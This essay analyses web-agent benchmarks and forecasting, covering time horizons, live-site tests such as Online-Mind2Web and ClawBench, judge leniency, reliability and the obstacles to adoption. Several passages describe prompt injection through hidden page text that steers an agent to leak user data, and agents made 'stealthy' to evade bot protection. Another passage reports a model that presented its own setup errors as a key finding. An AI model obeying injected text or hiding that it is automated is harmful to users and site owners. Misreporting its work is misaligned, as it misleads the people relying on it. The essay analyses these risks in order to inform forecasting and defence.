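Ho (2025) raised a broader objection in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asking why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer is that time horizons vary enormously with the kind of task. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Ho's example of a short horizon was OSWorld, where agents at the time completed just over 40% of tasks that took people about two minutes.

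Reliability also matters. The best model's time horizon fell from one hour to about 15 minutes at 80% success and, by a crude extrapolation, to under a minute at 99%. Real tasks also depend on context that a benchmark may supply or leave out. For example, an agent that writes fluent emails can't answer one properly without knowing what the sender and the user have already agreed.

Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, replied that horizons and growth rates do vary between domains. He predicted that benchmarks closer to economically valuable work would be harder by a constant factor but that agents would improve on them at similar rates. Another commenter on Ho's essay expected slower improvement. This is the most important disagreement for forecasters. If web horizons stay 50 times shorter than software horizons, web agents trail by between five and six doublings, or just under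 two years at four months per doubling. If web horizons grow more slowly than software horizons, the lag keeps growing. The OSWorld 2.0 check fits Kwa's prediction but is too imprecise to rule out slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the gap between benchmark trends and real work is widening.

### Which trend timeline forecasts use

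Forecasts of automated AI research rely mainly on evidence from software and research. AI 2027 extrapolated time horizons, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project describing METR's measure as the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. These extrapolations are sensitive to how much shorter each doubling time is assumed to be than the last. METR's January note says that changing this assumption alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

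By November 2026 the project was giving more weight to direct evidence of AI speeding up research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. The biggest influence on their forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They also extrapolated from reports of how much AI helps with research and how much of Anthropic's work it has automated.

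Web-agent benchmark scores add little to that kind of forecast. AI researchers write code, run experiments and interpret results, and an agent can do most of this without having to navigate websites such as online stores.

Lifland and colleagues also forecast a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

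Web scores matter more for this milestone because it covers every white-collar job, so its date depends on the skills AI masters last. Many office workers spend much of the day in web applications, updating customer records, ordering supplies or filing claims. An agent that can program for a week but loses track partway through a 90-minute expense claim would not meet the milestone.

The web trend alone implies a later date. A computer-use horizon of 20 minutes in June 2026 would need about seven doublings to reach a 40-hour week. That would take until late 2028 if each doubling took four months, or until mid-2030 if each took seven. Someone who accepts either rate but expects full automation of office work much later than those dates must think something else will take longer, such as reliability, judgment or the skills that no web benchmark tests.

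Even under the faster extrapolation, web agents would not reach a one-week horizon before 2028. In the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, however, automated researchers speed up AI progress, so web skills could improve much faster than the past trend. The web trend is therefore most useful to forecasters who doubt this acceleration will happen, or who expect the skills that improve more slowly to lag despite it.

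## The gap between benchmark scores and agents in real use

Forecasters who extrapolate WebArena scores or time horizons usually want to know when people will hand real work to agents, but a high score is only partial evidence that they will. An agent that can book a flight may still fail one time in four, and even a perfectly reliable agent is no use if the airline's site blocks it. Ability, reliability and use therefore need separate evidence, and most published numbers measure ability.

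### Ability on live websites

A live-site benchmark runs agents on real, changing websites instead of fixed copies. WebVoyager, one of the most widely used, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon and Google Maps. By early 2025 developers were reporting success rates of around 90% on it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on a new live-site benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and found much lower success rates. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude's computer-use agent 56.3%. The other four, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, all scored about 30%.

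To build the benchmark, the researchers sampled 650 tasks from an older dataset and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept or rewrote some of the rest and added new ones, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 sites. In one task, the agent has to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Agents started on the right site and could not use Google. At least two people judged every run.

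WebVoyager's scores were higher partly because its tasks were easy. A crude agent that typed a query into Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge was also lenient, because it read the agent's final answer and could accept a false report of success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later compared that judge with human labels and found that it passed at least 45% of the failed runs. At that rate, an agent that completed 60% of its tasks would score 78%.

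Operator completed 83.1% of easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer. Over half of its errors on the benchmark involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

### Why GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on one live test and 6.5% on another

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen a long way. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4, working from screenshots alone, and 70.9% for the Agent Mode of its Atlas browser. OpenAI did not say how it judged the runs. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, adds that OpenAI published no scaffold or task-level results either. (Müller runs Browser Use, which sells a competing agent and reports 97% for it under its own judge.)

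The choice of judge can move a score by more than ten points. Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge, WebJudge, that evaluates an agent's actions and the most relevant screenshots but not its final answer. On the same Operator runs, WebJudge gave a score of 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the benchmark, now asks developers to use o4-mini and lists human and automatic verdicts on separate leaderboards. The table combines results from Xue and colleagues, OpenAI and Steel.dev.

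| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% (o4-mini) | Not given |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | Not given |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | Not given |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | Not given |
| Atlas Agent Mode | Not given | Not given | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | Not given | 92.8% |
| Browser Use Cloud | Not given | Not given | 97.0% |

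A lenient judge probably can't explain most of GPT-5.4's lead over Operator. If OpenAI's judge passed 45% of failed runs and never rejected a successful one, the reported 92.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 87%. GPT-5.4's true rate would fall to Operator's 61.3% only if the judge passed about four out of five failed runs. These estimates assume that OpenAI counted all 300 tasks, but Müller says many companies drop the ones they consider impossible.

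A month later, *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported results that look incompatible with that. It tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%.

To avoid placing real orders, the researchers had a person complete each task first and identify the network request that would commit it. A browser extension then blocked that request whenever an agent sent it. An AI judge compared the agent's run with the person's. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 85% of GPT-5.4's runs and put the model's success rate at 8.5%, so errors by the AI judge don't explain the low score.

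Online-Mind2Web mostly tests whether an agent can find something, while ClawBench tests whether it can copy a user's details into long forms and submit them, and one wrong field can fail the task. Xue and colleagues also left sites with strong bot protection out of Online-Mind2Web, and such protection often stopped agents on ClawBench. Zhang and colleagues ran every model on ClawBench in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, which may suit some models badly. Scaffolds also affect scores on Online-Mind2Web, where GPT-5 scored 42.3% in one scaffold and 32.0% in another, according to *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University.

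GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is poor evidence that it can't fill in a form, because it usually gave up early. It quit 85 of its 153 runs and averaged 13 tool calls per task, compared with a median of 64 in Sonnet 4.6's successful runs. Most of the other models often reached the last page but stopped before submitting the form or placing the order. Stopping there is sensible when a user is supposed to approve the purchase, but this test had no user to give approval.

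The best ClawBench score, 33.3%, is also out of date. On Browser Use's separate test, Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.0% and Claude Fable 5, released later, scored 80.0%. Current models would probably beat 33.3% on ClawBench, but 68 of its 153 tasks were not completed by any of the eight models in April, and success on some of those may depend more on the site than on the agent.

### Reliability over many tasks

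All these scores are averages over different tasks, but someone who gives an agent a list of errands needs every one done. The agent cotomi Act completes 75.7% of WebArena tasks. If an agent had that chance of completing each errand, independently of the others, it would complete all 20 errands on a list 0.4% of the time (0.757^20). At 92.8%, it would do so 22% of the time. It would need a success rate of 96.6% for a 50% chance of completing all 20, and 99.5% for a 90% chance.

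That calculation is reasonable for 20 different tasks picked at random, but it can be badly wrong for the same chore repeated 20 times, because failures cluster in particular tasks. In METR's results, GPT-5 averaged about 50% success on tasks near its time horizon. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would all succeed about once in a million. But GPT-5 always completed one-third of those tasks, and it would presumably complete any one of them 20 times in a row.

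A web agent with an average success rate of 92.8% has between a 22% and a 92.8% chance of completing a randomly chosen chore 20 times in a row. The chance is 22% if every chore is equally risky, and 92.8% if the agent always completes some chores and never completes the others. The second kind of agent is very useful to a person who can find out which chores work, but much less useful to someone whose tasks keep changing.

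Retrying fixes only the failures that vary from run to run, and someone has to notice them. One customer quoted in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 announcement tested the model on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and within three attempts every time, compared with roughly 73% to 79% for earlier models. This is a testimonial that OpenAI chose to publish. An average success rate in the nineties is enough for this kind of work because the tasks are similar and a failed one can presumably be run again, whereas retrying a purchase may produce two orders.

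Benchmark averages can also overstate reliability because copied sites rarely break. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds ordinary faults to WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, a set of replicas of popular sites. It alters the traffic between the agent and the website, so neither needs changing. It can delay a page by ten seconds and then show a connection error, return a server error, or hold back the code that makes buttons work. A person would usually respond to these faults by refreshing the page.

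The agents in the main experiments, all running on GPT-4o, did significantly worse with the faults than without them. Kara and colleagues also ran the agents through the tool with no faults added, to check that the tool itself was not causing failures. They also tried telling the agents to refresh the page after an error. The experiment is good evidence that a fault-free test misses a weakness in the agents. It can't show how often agents fail in real use, because the researchers chose how often the faults occurred, and GPT-4o is several generations behind the models people now use.

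### From Operator to current products

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a beta for developers and warned that it was experimental and error-prone. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and promised that it would do chores such as ordering groceries and filling in forms. Users could not leave Operator unattended for long, because it asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email and handed control back to them for passwords, card details and CAPTCHAs. It also declined banking transactions.

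OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT's agent in July 2025 and released Atlas that October. GPT-5.4 then became its first general-purpose model with computer use built in. Developers can write their own confirmation policies for it, so a company can let the agent submit a routine form without asking. Anthropic has also made computer use part of its general models.

Xue and colleagues found that Operator was slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on hard ones. The OpenAI customer working with property-tax sites reported that GPT-5.4 finished sessions about three times faster than earlier models and used about 70% fewer tokens.

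The cost of a completed chore depends heavily on how often the agent fails. On ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per attempt, or about $22.50 per completed chore at its 33.3% success rate. GLM-5, an open-weight model that completed 24.2%, cost $0.64 per attempt, or about $2.60 per completed chore. Neither figure includes the time a user would spend checking which chores the agent had completed. Few people would pay $22.50 to have a form filled in, so on these numbers price alone could have kept the strongest agent out of everyday use.

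Evidence about how much people use these products is thin and mostly anecdotal. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) calls OpenAI's model "a generation ahead" at using a computer. He had built a personal agent on Anthropic's models and says he was biased towards them, which makes his praise more credible. But he is also far more committed to agents than most people who book flights or file expenses.

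### Obstacles that copied sites leave out

Any agent can get into WebArena's sites. Real sites require accounts, and many send a code to the user's phone or try to block automated visitors. Even ClawBench leaves out tasks with compulsory phone codes or identity checks, so its scores cover the more accessible part of the web. Bot protection still stopped many of its runs, and some agents ran out of time retrying. On live sites, an agent can therefore score higher by better hiding that it is automated. Müller lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among the improvements to Browser Use's agent.

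Some site owners also object to agents in court. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as automated. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's permissions. A better model would not settle that dispute. An agent that identifies itself as automated is also easier for a site to block.

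Hostile instructions are a danger even on sites that allow agents. An agent decides what to do next by reading the page, so an attacker can hide text in a product review or forum post that tells it to do something else, such as send the user's private data to another address. Kara and colleagues cite a report by the browser company Brave that Comet was vulnerable to this. They also tested agents with a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to a malicious site. WebArena has no attackers, so an agent that obeys any instruction it reads can still get a top score there. The approvals that slow an agent down help defend against such attacks, which is one reason developers can't simply remove them.

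### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents under conditions that remove many of these obstacles. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centers. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

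In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Like the partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, 65% is not a completion rate. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

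In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. An employee could easily miss this mistake in the finished report and would have to check the setup to find it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work that needed judgment.

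Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Epoch AI had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing each task once AI can do it makes the average score a poor measure of progress, because the remaining tasks are always ones that AI can't yet do. A count of the tasks removed would be more useful to a forecaster.

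### Whether ability is what holds back adoption

Slow adoption does not prove that agents lack ability. A capable agent may go unused because a site blocks it, an employer won't give it a password, it costs too much, or people are used to doing the job themselves. If so, adoption could grow quickly after a change in rules or prices, even if the models don't improve.

Epoch AI's results count against that explanation for its own office work. The models had accounts and permission, and the staff showed they were willing to automate by handing over the chart task once the output was good enough. The models did not do the other work well enough. The case against the explanation is weaker for everyday web chores, where bot protection, refusals and buttons the agents left unpressed caused many of the failures on ClawBench.

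Researchers would get better evidence by changing one obstacle at a time. For example, they could measure how much blocking matters by comparing the same agent's success on the same shopping sites with and without the owners' permission. Where owners won't cooperate, researchers could use the scoring method of Rosset and colleagues, which grades how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets full credit for its work but fails on the outcome. If agents' work scores were high and their outcome scores low, access would be the main problem.

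Testing whether price or habit limits the use of agents requires data from the companies that sell them. If a large price cut left use unchanged among people who already had access, price was probably not what held them back. Records of the approval step would also help. If users almost always approve orders unchanged but still won't let the agent place them alone, caution or habit is holding them back. If they often have to correct the date or delivery address, the agent isn't ready to place orders alone.
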